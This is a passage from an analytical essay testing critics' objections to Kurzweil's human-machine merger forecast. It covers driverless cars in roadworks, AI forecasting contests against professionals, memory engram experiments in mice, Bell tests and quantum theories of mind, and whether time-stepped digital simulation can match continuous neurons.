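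Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not count as crashes. Its human benchmarks also come from surface streets. A low crash rate in cities therefore does not show how the cars behave in a closed lane full of workers. People also drive into roadworks, sometimes with terrible results, and a proper comparison would need to include how often they do.

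This is close to the failure that Mind Matters and Jaeger would expect. The closed lane no longer matches the map, and a driver has to work out why a patrol car is weaving slowly across the road. Three cars entered the same zone, which also fits Gilder's worry that an error in one machine will be repeated in all of them, although a correction can reach a whole fleet just as quickly.

People still have a clear advantage over driverless cars in unfamiliar places. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds can hire a car in Lisbon and drive away, while Waymo's cars rely on maps made in advance and can turn to remote staff for advice. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level machines arguably includes this ability, but a merger of humans and machines does not depend on it. The industry's choice of Level 4, in which cars drive themselves only under set conditions, was a sensible way to start a business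 and is not evidence of what machines will be able to do in 2045.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting contests come closer to the complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith describe, since the questions are about elections, prices and epidemics. The bots in these contests use language models to search the news and assign probabilities to events, so they are not limited to what the models learned in training.

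On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, for the first time. Hundreds of people and programs had forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Those who were closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it.

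The start-up Mantic came second. CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) gives an example of how it gained an edge. Early in the contest, the consensus put Abelardo De La Espriella's chance of becoming Colombia's president at around 30 per cent, while Mantic's program put it at about 40 per cent. He won. A single election can't show which estimate was better, but many small advantages like this add up.

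An AFP report carried by The Straits Times in October, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, put AI models on a par with the best "superforecasters", people whose predictions are markedly better than most. The Cup alone doesn't establish this, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future by a writer who works with a rival AI start-up, calls such results more like exhibition matches than stringent head-to-head competition.

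Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval. In the spring of 2026, as Metaculus explains, 173 bots competed on 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. They then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on the other questions, and compared that team with the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for each season:

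| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the bots and the professionals performed equally well. For a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means it was about a quarter of one per cent lower. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94 per cent of the time.

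That doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring result was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Individual people also still do slightly better than individual bots, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. But that was down from nine in the spring, and a lead of 20 points has almost disappeared in about a year.

Forecasting bots may owe some of their skill to people. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, whose forecasts dated from 2024. About half the questions on this test come from prediction platforms, and the forecaster sees the current market price or crowd estimate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed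 the results and found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Without the price, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5, barely above the 50 earned by always answering 50 per cent. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 71 by simply repeating it.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison is fair to them. But because both sides had the prices, parity on this test is weaker evidence of independent judgement than parity in FutureEval.

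Together, the contests show that machines can forecast a changing world at least a few months ahead about as well as skilled people can. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that neither people nor machines can predict such a world accurately, but a limit that applies to both would not keep machines below the human level. Weather forecasts, for example, become no better than chance after about 15 days, whether people or machines make them, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

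### Events that hardly ever happen

A good score over one season is poor evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose a contest asked about 99 unrelated disasters, each with a true probability of 1 per cent. A careful forecaster answers 1 per cent every time, and a complacent one answers 0.1 per cent. In about 37 per cent of such contests no disaster happens, and the complacent forecaster wins by about 0.9 points a question on the scoring rule that Metaculus uses. That is more than three times the professionals' lead in the summer of 2026. When a disaster does happen, the complacent forecaster loses by about 230 points on that question, but several seasons might pass before then.

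Peters's distinction matters here because a country goes through one sequence of events, and a single missed catastrophe can outweigh years of accurate forecasts. His bet also helps in judging AI forecasters' profits. Hindustan Times mentions a developer at the start-up Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so the developer is no more typical than the few big winners among Peters's players. FutureSearch, another start-up, had made 6 per cent on $100,000 since June.

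The contests also have not tested forecasts over many years, or forecasts of what would happen if a government chose a different policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, in researchers' tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

The same essay describes how the best human forecasters and the best machines have both repeatedly failed to predict progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances, and this method fails when change speeds up. Landgrebe and Smith's warning about shifting statistics is right here,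 but it applies to human forecasters as much as to programs. Kurzweil's date for the merger is a forecast about AI made decades in advance, so a bot's or a professional's success at four-month questions gives little reason to trust their view of it.

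## Quantum entanglement and stored memories: do minds depend only on local causes?

Gilder's locality assumption is that people's actions reflect only the physical forces acting on them here and now. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he explains that minds would then respond to local inputs "rather than to imagined or remembered outcomes and influences elsewhere." The assumption is thus partly about the ability to think about events that have not happened, which forecasters and planners need.

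Mind Matters offers two kinds of counterexample. One is United Airlines Flight 93, whose passengers fought their hijackers on 11 September 2001 and prevented further deaths, although they couldn't save themselves. The other comes from physics, for which the article cites *The Age of Entanglement* (2009), a book by Gilder's daughter Louisa about experiments whose results seem to violate locality.

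These objections are independent. The passengers show that people act on thoughts about absent things, while the physics concerns particles whose behaviour matches over long distances. Neither Gilder's explanation nor the article describes how entangled particles would help anyone remember or imagine.

### A fear that light can switch on

Most neuroscientists think a past event affects an animal through a physical trace it left in the brain, called an engram. In *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) describe how they and their colleagues tested this idea in mice by switching engrams on.

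For the first experiment, published in 2012, the researchers altered neurons in the dentate gyrus, which helps the brain tell places apart. Any of these neurons that became active would make a light-sensitive protein, unless the mouse's food contained a particular antibiotic. The researchers could choose which experience to label by changing the diet. They took the mice off the antibiotic, gave them electric shocks to the feet in one chamber and then put them back on it. The next day they put the mice in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened. When blue light from an implanted optical fibre activated the labelled neurons, the mice froze, as frightened mice do.

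The effect depended on which neurons the light activated. Mice that had explored the first chamber without shocks had about as many active neurons, roughly 6 per cent of those in the dentate gyrus, but light did not make them freeze. Light also did not cause freezing in mice whose labelled neurons had been active in a harmless chamber, even though these mice had since been shocked elsewhere.

In 2013 the team planted a false memory in mice. They labelled the neurons that were active while the mice explored a harmless chamber, A, then shocked the mice in chamber B while using light to reactivate those neurons. Back in A, the mice froze, although they had never been shocked there. They froze much less in a third chamber, so they had not become fearful everywhere. The false memory and the real one activated similar shares of neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

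Later studies have extended these results. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), shining light on neurons labelled when mice were 17 days old brought back a fear the animals had forgotten by adulthood. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) cites an experiment in which silencing labelled neurons during recall weakened the fear. The labelled neurons probably only give access to the memory, since *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) found neurons for a single memory in many parts of the brain.

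### Events that never happened

The false memory is especially useful for judging Gilder's argument. The mice feared chamber A as if they had received a shock there, but that shock never happened, so it can't have influenced them from a distance. Their fear came from the present state of their brains and the sight and smell of the chamber. Real memories presumably work the same way, except that the remembered event did happen and changed the neurons.

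Imagined outcomes are similar. The passengers on Flight 93 had learned by telephone about the other hijacked planes, and they acted to prevent an attack on another target. Because of them, that attack never happened, so it can't have caused their decision. They acted because they expected an attack, and that expectation was already in their minds when they decided.

A thought can therefore be about something distant without that thing acting directly on the thinker. The same is true of computers. A route planner avoids a traffic jam 30 kilometres ahead because a report has changed its memory. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero examined possible future positions, most of which never appeared on the board. Yet every circuit in these machines responds only to the voltages that reach it.

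If "immediate physical forces" excludes what an agent has stored, the locality assumption is false of people. On that reading it is also false of route-planning software, and no forecaster needs to assume it. If stored memories and plans count as part of the agent's present physical state, memory and imagination are not counterexamples.

### A correlate is not a thought

Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, can accept all the mouse experiments and say that the active neurons accompany the memory but are not the memory itself. Freezing is only behaviour, and Ramirez and colleagues leave open whether the planted memory included anything like a remembered episode or was just a conditioned reaction.

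Human patients can say what they experience. Ramirez and colleagues cite Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients to find the source of their seizures. When he stimulated parts of the temporal lobe, 8 per cent of patients reported vivid memories. This suggests that activating brain tissue can produce an experience as well as a reaction. But Penfield came to favour dualism late in life, partly because he never found a place where an electrode made a patient believe or decide something.

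Penfield's observation is rather weak evidence, because a decision may depend on activity across much of the brain, which a crude electrode would be unlikely to reproduce. The general point about correlates is harder to answer, because no experiment on engrams explains why a memory feels like anything.

Dualism limits what machines can do only if the non-physical mind changes what neurons do. Some neurons would then fire, or stay quiet, in ways that their physical state and inputs didn't account for, even allowing for chance. Nobody has found such neurons, though current recordings could easily miss a small effect in a human brain. If the mind doesn't affect neurons, a machine could in principle match everything a person does, and the dualist's objection would apply only to whether the machine was conscious.

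### Two diamonds in Delft

The objection from physics starts with entanglement. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, Gilder describes it as a lasting connection between particles that have interacted, so that one behaves as if it reacts to what happens to the other, however far apart they are. An ordinary explanation would be that the particles carry matching instructions from when they were together, like a pair of gloves posted in separate boxes. Someone who opens one box and finds the left glove knows at once that the other box holds the right one, although nothing has travelled between them.

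In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed how to test that explanation. The usual version of his test is called CHSH, after the four physicists who proposed it. Two separated devices each receive a random input, 0 or 1, and each gives an output of +1 or −1. Over many trials, experimenters multiply the two outputs and take the average product, E, for each combination of inputs. They then calculate

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

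Suppose each particle carries instructions. The first device would give a₀ for input 0 and a₁ for input 1, and the second would give b₀ or b₁. For any one set of instructions, the sum is

a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Since b₀ and b₁ are each +1 or −1, they are either equal or opposite. One bracket is therefore zero and the other is +2 or −2, so the sum is always +2 or −2. Its average cannot be more than 2, however the instructions vary from trial to trial. Quantum mechanics predicts that entangled particles can reach an average of 2√2, or about 2.83.

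Hensen, Bernien and colleagues carried out this test at Delft University of Technology and reported it in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015). They entangled two electrons in diamonds 1,280 metres apart. Light needs 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance, and each laboratory chose its input and finished its measurement within that time, so neither device could have received a signal about the other's input. The team counted every trial in which a separate signal had confirmed the entanglement, so missing results could not inflate the score.

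Successful entanglement was so rare that 245 trials took 220 hours. The result was S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. Hensen and colleagues calculated that devices limited to local instructions would do at least this well no more than 3.9 per cent of the time, even if they had a memory of earlier trials. This is fairly modest evidence on its own, but the Delft team ran the test again. In *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016), they noted that two other groups had since found violations with photons and a third had seen the first signs of one with rubidium atoms.

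These experiments show that three assumptions cannot all be true: that no influence travels faster than light (locality), that measurements reveal properties the particles already had, and that the choice of inputs is independent of the particles. Some physicists keep locality and reject one of the others. Mind Matters is therefore a little too definite when it says that physics violates locality, though many physicists would agree with that claim.

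### Why entanglement cannot carry a message

Neither Delft laboratory could use the electrons to send the other even a yes or no. Whatever input the first laboratory chooses, the second gets +1 about half the time and −1 the other half, in a random order. Every term in S multiplies a result from one laboratory by a result from the other, so the pattern appears only when somebody compares the two records, and one of those records has to be sent by ordinary means. Quantum mechanics implies that no measurement on entangled particles can send a message by itself.

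To remember a shock, a mouse needs information about it, which entanglement alone can't deliver. Even if brains were full of entangled particles, information about distant or past events would still have to come through ordinary signals and stored traces.

Bell's theorem also doesn't prevent a computer from simulating entangled particles. A program can calculate both outputs together and reach 2.83, because the two simulated laboratories share one memory. The limit of 2 applies to separate devices that can't communicate during a trial. Parts of a brain can communicate, since light would cross a human brain in about half a nanosecond and a fast nerve signal could cross it in a couple of milliseconds.

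If thinking depended on large entangled states, simulating a brain might take more computing than an ordinary computer could ever do in practice. When particles with two possible states are entangled, each particle added to the group generally doubles how many numbers are needed to describe it exactly. Describing 300 particles would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

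### Quantum states in a warm brain

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed the best-known theory that thinking depends on quantum states. Penrose had argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human understanding is not computable. He and Hameroff looked for a physical basis for this understanding in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape.

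They propose that the proteins in these tubes, called tubulins, can enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two different shapes. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, give the theory's rule for how long this lasts:

t = ħ/E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics and E is the gravitational energy involved in separating the two arrangements of matter. After time t the superposition collapses, and the collapse produces a moment of consciousness. More tubulins mean more energy and an earlier collapse. About 20 billion tubulins would have to stay in superposition together to produce a collapse every 25 milliseconds, which would match a common rhythm of brain activity.

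Superpositions are difficult to maintain because collisions and electrical forces from the surroundings quickly destroy them, leaving particles that behave in the ordinary way. This process is called decoherence. Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly it would happen in the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. He estimated that collisions would end that state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and that a superposition in a microtubule would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take at least a hundredth of a second, which is a hundred billion times longer than the microtubule estimate.

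Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had tested the wrong theory. They agreed that whole neurons can't stay in superposition, but said their theory never required it. For microtubules, Tegmark had considered a disturbance in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. Their theory separates atomic nuclei by only about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less. With this and other corrections, they calculated that a superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also noticed that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe.

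The correction is fair, since a critic should test the theory its supporters hold. But 10⁻⁴ seconds is still 250 times too short for the original rhythm of 25 milliseconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that ordered water and a protein gel shield the tubes, which would extend the time to a hundredth or a tenth of a second, but nobody has shown that this shielding happens in living neurons.

Later versions of the theory need superpositions to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds. By the formula above, however, a shorter time requires more energy and therefore more tubulins, which is a much harder requirement to meet. Ma and Wang put the number at 10¹⁵, about one ten-thousandth of all the tubulins in the brain.

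Tegmark's calculation does not rule out every quantum theory of the brain. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004), found the Penrose-Hameroff theory incompatible with decoherence but thought that other quantum models might be compatible with it. The physicist Henry Stapp had already described one in *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's paper of the same title. In Stapp's theory, thoughts influence the brain even though decoherence destroys the states that a quantum computer would use. This is closer to what a dualist needs, but the theory starts from an interpretation of quantum mechanics that already gives minds a special role, so it isn't independent evidence that they have one.

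Another physicist, Matthew Fisher, has suggested a way for entanglement to link distant neurons. In his theory, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms become entangled inside tiny clusters of calcium phosphate. Two such clusters in different neurons could then make both neurons release their chemical signals at the same time. Ma and Wang describe a test in mice using two forms of calcium, only one of which has a nucleus with the magnetic property called spin. Lowering calcium in the brain deepened anaesthesia, and both forms reversed the effect about equally well. If nuclear spins mattered as Fisher proposed, the two forms should have had different effects.

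### Anaesthetised rats

Supporters of Penrose and Hameroff have looked for evidence in anaesthesia, since anaesthetic gases bind to microtubules. If this is how the gases cause unconsciousness, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay it. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats such a drug. They then measured how long the anaesthetic isoflurane took to stop a rat from turning itself over when placed on its back. On average, this took 69 seconds longer than before the drug. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

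The sessions with the drug all came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to the anaesthetic. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the increase, and concluded that the drug must have caused the rest. But when they left out eight extreme measurements, the likely range for the whole increase fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, nearly all of it within what they said tolerance could explain. Their estimate was very uncertain, and tolerance might have had no effect, so the drug may still have worked. A matched group of rats given only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much clearer.

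Other studies provide some support. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory carried out the rat experiment, writes in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that a study in mice has "dramatically confirmed" that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. Ma and Wang say more cautiously that the mouse study broadly replicated the effect.

Even a reliable effect would not show that consciousness depends on quantum states. Neurons also use microtubules to transport materials, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that disrupting this transport could reduce signals between neurons. Isoflurane also has other targets. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025), researchers altered a calcium channel so that isoflurane no longer activated it, and the mice became more resistant to the anaesthetic. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption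 of Conscious-State Organization* (2026) reviews evidence that anaesthetics also interfere with cells' energy supply, but does not find a single mechanism of this kind shared by all anaesthetics.

Experiments on microtubules outside the body come closer to testing the quantum part of the theory. After light excites a microtubule in solution, the energy travels about 6.6 nanometres along it, which Ma and Wang consider difficult to explain in purely classical terms. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that two anaesthetics cut the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is about 8 nanometres, and far less than the distance a single quantum state would have to span to cover thousands of neurons.

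### What the forecast needs

Kurzweil answered the quantum objection in his 2005 book, part of which appears in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. He said there was no evidence that microtubules perform quantum computing or that consciousness requires it. He added that if microtubules did perform it, engineers could build machines that used quantum effects too.

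His first claim needs only a small update, because there is now evidence of quantum effects in microtubules but not of quantum computing in a living brain. The second is right in principle, since quantum physics isn't limited to living things, but it gives less support to his timetable. Penrose thinks the collapse of a superposition does something no computation can do, so even today's quantum computers would not be enough. If Penrose is right, Kurzweil's virtual neurons might need hardware nobody yet knows how to design.

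Mind Matters reports a different objection to quantum computers from Gilder, who thinks that they still need an observer to interpret them and that they accumulate errors. The first point repeats his argument about the interpretant. The second is an engineering problem, and Google researchers made progress on it in 2024 by showing that errors can become rarer as a quantum memory grows.

Quantum states would matter more for copying a person than for a merger. Under quantum mechanics, no one can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so an exact copy of a person would be impossible if the mind depended on every detail of its quantum state. Kurzweil doubts that the mind depends on such detail, because his own quantum state changed while he was writing a sentence about it. In a merger, the living brain would stay in place and keep whatever quantum states it has.

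The forecast therefore requires only that what a brain does next depends, apart from chance, on its present physical state and the physical signals that reach it. This claim is weaker than locality in Bell's sense, and it allows for people acting on what they remember or imagine. Kurzweil accepts something like it when he says that patterns of matter and energy are enough to explain human intelligence. The engram experiments support the claim, and the Bell tests don't contradict it. To refute it, Gilder would need evidence of an influence that changes what people do without passing through any physical signal or stored trace.

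## A neuron simulated in time steps: does digital time leave anything out?

If a brain's next state depends on its present physical state and the signals reaching it, a computer could try to calculate the brain's states one step at a time. Gilder objects to what he calls the digital time assumption, that time is objective and advances in discrete increments. In a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he replies that time "may be both continuous and infinite, not discrete and capped." The article adds that people don't experience time the way a machine does.

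These remarks mix three separate questions: whether physical time comes in steps, whether a simulation of a continuous process may use steps, and whether a machine's clock would affect how a mind running on it experienced time.

Nobody knows whether physical time comes in steps. Established theories treat it as continuous, while some speculative ones have a shortest interval, usually near 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which is far too short to measure. The forecast doesn't depend on the answer, because engineers already use computers to solve equations in which time is continuous. Kurzweil himself says in his 2005 book that the brain does most of its computing with continuous quantities rather than digital ones. The forecast does depend on how much error the time steps introduce into a simulation.

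### A neuron charging for ten milliseconds

One of the simplest models of a neuron is a "leaky" one, the general kind that Shiu and colleagues used for the fly. An incoming current raises the cell's voltage, but charge leaks out faster as the voltage rises, so under a steady current the voltage levels off. If V is the voltage as a fraction of its final level, then

τ dV/dt = 1 − V

The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron reacts, and 10 milliseconds is a realistic value. The voltage rises at a rate proportional to the gap between its current and final values. The equation's exact solution is V = 1 − e^(−t/τ), so after 10 milliseconds the neuron has reached 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent, of its final voltage.

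A computer can approximate this by working out the rate of change, assuming that it stays constant for a short time Δt, and then working it out again:

new V = old V + (Δt/τ)(1 − old V)

With steps of 1 millisecond, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The first takes the voltage to 10 per cent, slightly above the true 9.5 per cent, because the real rate falls during the millisecond. After ten steps the remaining gap is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent, so the voltage is 65.1 per cent. Shorter steps do better:

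| Length of step | Steps | Voltage after 10 ms | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 10 | 65.1% | 1.92 |
| 0.1 ms | 100 | 63.4% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 ms | 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.02 |

Cutting the time step tenfold reduces the error about tenfold. But with a very long step, such as 25 milliseconds, the simulated voltage overshoots the level where it should settle, then swings back too far, and each swing is larger than the last.

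The error comes from the approximation, not from the steps themselves. In a real millisecond the gap shrinks to e^(−0.1), or 90.48 per cent, of its former size. A program that multiplies by e^(−0.1) instead of 0.9 is exactly right at every step. Nobody can solve the equations for more realistic neurons so neatly, so programmers have to rely on short steps or better approximations.

Events can also fall between steps. Suppose the neuron fires when it reaches 70 per cent of its final voltage. The exact solution puts that moment at 12.04 milliseconds, and a program can record the spike at 12.04 even if its steps are a millisecond long. The processor's own clock, which ticks billions of times a second, doesn't affect the result. The voltage would be the same whether the computer took a microsecond or a week to calculate one simulated millisecond.

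### Between the samples

Real inputs keep changing between the moments when a computer samples them, but the samples can still capture the whole signal. According to the sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon made famous in 1949, if a signal contains no frequencies above B cycles a second, then samples taken more than 2B times a second determine it completely, including its values between the samples.

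The reason is that a signal with no fast components can't swing away and back between two closely spaced samples, so only one sufficiently slow curve passes through all of them. To draw it, an engineer places a standard ripple at each sample, scales it to the sample's height and adds the ripples together. Each ripple is zero at all the other samples, so the combined curve still matches every sample. Compact discs rely on this. People hear frequencies up to about 20,000 cycles a second, and a disc stores 44,100 samples for each second of music.

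Sampling a signal too slowly gives wrong answers. A wave of 900 cycles a second, sampled 1,000 times a second, can produce the same numbers as a wave of 100 cycles a second. Wagon wheels in films seem to turn backwards for the same reason.

No real signal has a perfectly sharp upper frequency limit, so in practice the theorem holds only approximately. Neurons help by smoothing their inputs. In the model neuron, a current that alternates 1,000 times a second moves the voltage only 1.6 per cent as far as a steady current of the same strength. Hearing is a harder case because people locate sounds partly by differences in arrival time at the two ears, which can be as small as 10 microseconds. A simulation that sampled the sound every millisecond would lose these differences, but a programmer can choose shorter steps. Kurzweil describes a software model of hearing by the neuroscientist Lloyd Watts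 that locates sounds in real time and includes the cells that compare signals from the two ears.

A computer also rounds the voltage itself, whereas Gilder speaks of "infinite gradations". Those gradations would matter if a neuron could use them, but noise prevents that. Heat alone makes a typical neuron's voltage fluctuate by several millionths of a volt, and channels in the cell's membrane add more noise by opening and closing at random. A computer's ordinary 64-bit numbers can represent that voltage in steps hundreds of billions of times finer than the fluctuations from heat.

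Shannon also worked out how much information a noisy signal can carry. For the standard kind of random noise, the limit in bits per second is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. A signal with frequencies up to 1,000 cycles a second and a thousand times the power of the noise can carry about 10,000 bits a second. Only if N were zero would the limit be infinite.

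### Weights with infinitely many digits

Some mathematicians have asked what a neural network could do without any noise. They compare it with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, and it can run any program that an ordinary computer can. Siegelmann (1995), in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, argued that a fairly simple neural network could do more.

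In her network, each neuron adds up the values of the others, multiplied by fixed weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) summarises how what a network can compute depends on the values its neurons and weights can take. Networks whose neurons are only on or off are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Networks with fractions as weights can match a Turing machine, and those whose weights can be any real number can exceed it.

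The extra power comes from the digits. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet there is a number whose first binary digit is 1 if the first program stops and 0 if it doesn't, whose second digit does the same for the second program, and so on for every program. A network with this number as a weight could, roughly speaking, look up the answers by reading the digits one by one.

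The logician Martin Davis objected in *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002) that the weights are in effect inputs, so Siegelmann gets uncomputable answers because she has put in uncomputable numbers. A defender could reply that such numbers might occur naturally in brains. But the network would need extreme precision to use them. Siegelmann notes that the weights need about as many binary digits as the computation has steps, so 100 steps would require weights accurate to about one part in 10³⁰.

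Her result is also not enough to support Gilder's argument, because these networks update in steps. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) classifies neural networks of this type as continuous in their values but discrete in time. If brains had this power, a digital simulation would fall short because it rounds numbers, not because it runs in time steps.

Siegelmann assumed an environment without noise. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered noisy networks that have to sort sequences of inputs into two classes and be right with a probability fixed at some margin above one half. They proved that, under mild conditions on the noise, even an arbitrarily small amount reduces such a network to a finite automaton, however exact its weights and however long it runs. Roughly, noise blurs neighbouring states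 together until only a limited number can be distinguished. The proof covers spiking neurons that can fire at any instant within a window of, say, 30 milliseconds, so continuous firing times don't restore the advantage.

Any computer with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, so the term covers more capable machines than it may suggest. The theorem doesn't guarantee a simulation of practical size, because the number of states could be enormous. Still, a program can always contain a finite table, even if nobody knows what its entries should be. The limits are tighter when the noise resembles a bell curve. In *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann cite a proof that the answer of a network with such noise can depend only on a fixed number of its most recent inputs.

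UMass' *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory, describes a possible way around the problem. A network with ordinary fractions as weights could still exceed a Turing machine if it tossed a coin whose chance of landing heads was a suitable uncomputable number. The network would have to estimate that chance from the tosses, and each additional binary digit requires about four times as many tosses. Fifty digits would take around 10³⁰, and the rest of the network would have to work without noise. Nobody has found a reason to think that brains do this.

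### When a copy drifts

Noise and rounding errors have larger effects in a chaotic system, which amplifies small differences until they dominate. One example is a rule that doubles a number, drops anything before the decimal point and repeats. Starting from 0.3, it should give 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then repeat those four values forever. A computer using 64-bit numbers stores 0.3 with a tiny rounding error. Each doubling moves the stored binary digits one place to the left and fills the gap with a zero. After 54 doublings only zeros are left, so the result stays at 0.

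This is worse than drifting off course, because the simulation no longer behaves in the same kind of way as the original. Adding a little randomness at each step, as heat does in any physical system, fixes the problem. The number then keeps wandering unpredictably, as almost every starting number does under the rule.

Brain activity may be chaotic too. If small differences in it doubled every 10 milliseconds, a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ would grow as large as the signal after about 53 doublings, or half a second. Noise from heat, which is already about one part in 15,000 of a neuron's voltage range, would need only 14 doublings, or 0.14 seconds. A living brain returned to exactly the same state would therefore depart from its earlier course well before a simulation's rounding errors had any effect.

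A simulated brain could therefore behave like the original without repeating its history. Kurzweil accepts this, and says a copy based on his state a minute ago would still pass a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test, in which judges would try to tell it from him. As with the simulated worm, a stricter standard would be unfair because the original can't repeat itself either.

### Circuits without steps

Kurzweil's general reply to critics such as Thomas Ray is that digital methods can imitate analogue ones to any desired accuracy. This is right for a single neuron over a few seconds. Over longer periods, chaos makes accuracy harder to maintain, because each extra binary digit of precision delays the simulation's divergence from the neuron only by the time an error takes to double. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, similarly writes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological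 naturalism* that digital simulations of other kinds of computation "could not be guaranteed to be exact", which is true, but living neurons aren't exact either.

Kurzweil goes too far when he adds that analogue machines can't do everything digital ones can. In theory, Siegelmann's networks with fractional weights can run any program. In practice, every digital chip is built from transistors, which Kurzweil himself calls essentially analogue devices. They become digital only because the circuit compares their output with a threshold.

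His better argument is that the machines in his forecast need not be digital. A 10-megaohm resistor and a 1-nanofarad capacitor form a circuit with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Its voltage follows the model neuron's equation continuously, without time steps. Engineers once built large machines on similar principles. Bournez and Pouly describe the Differential Analyser, which Vannevar Bush's team built at MIT in 1931 and which solved differential equations mechanically. By the 1960s digital machines were displacing its successors.

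Carver Mead, an American engineer, revived analogue computing to imitate nerves. His circuits use transistors in their natural analogue mode, and one of his chips performs the functions of the retina. Kurzweil estimates that this approach increases capacity by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because a few transistors can do what takes thousands in a digital circuit. A gain of that size in today's chips would cut the power that a simulated human brain might need from about ten megawatts to between one and ten kilowatts.

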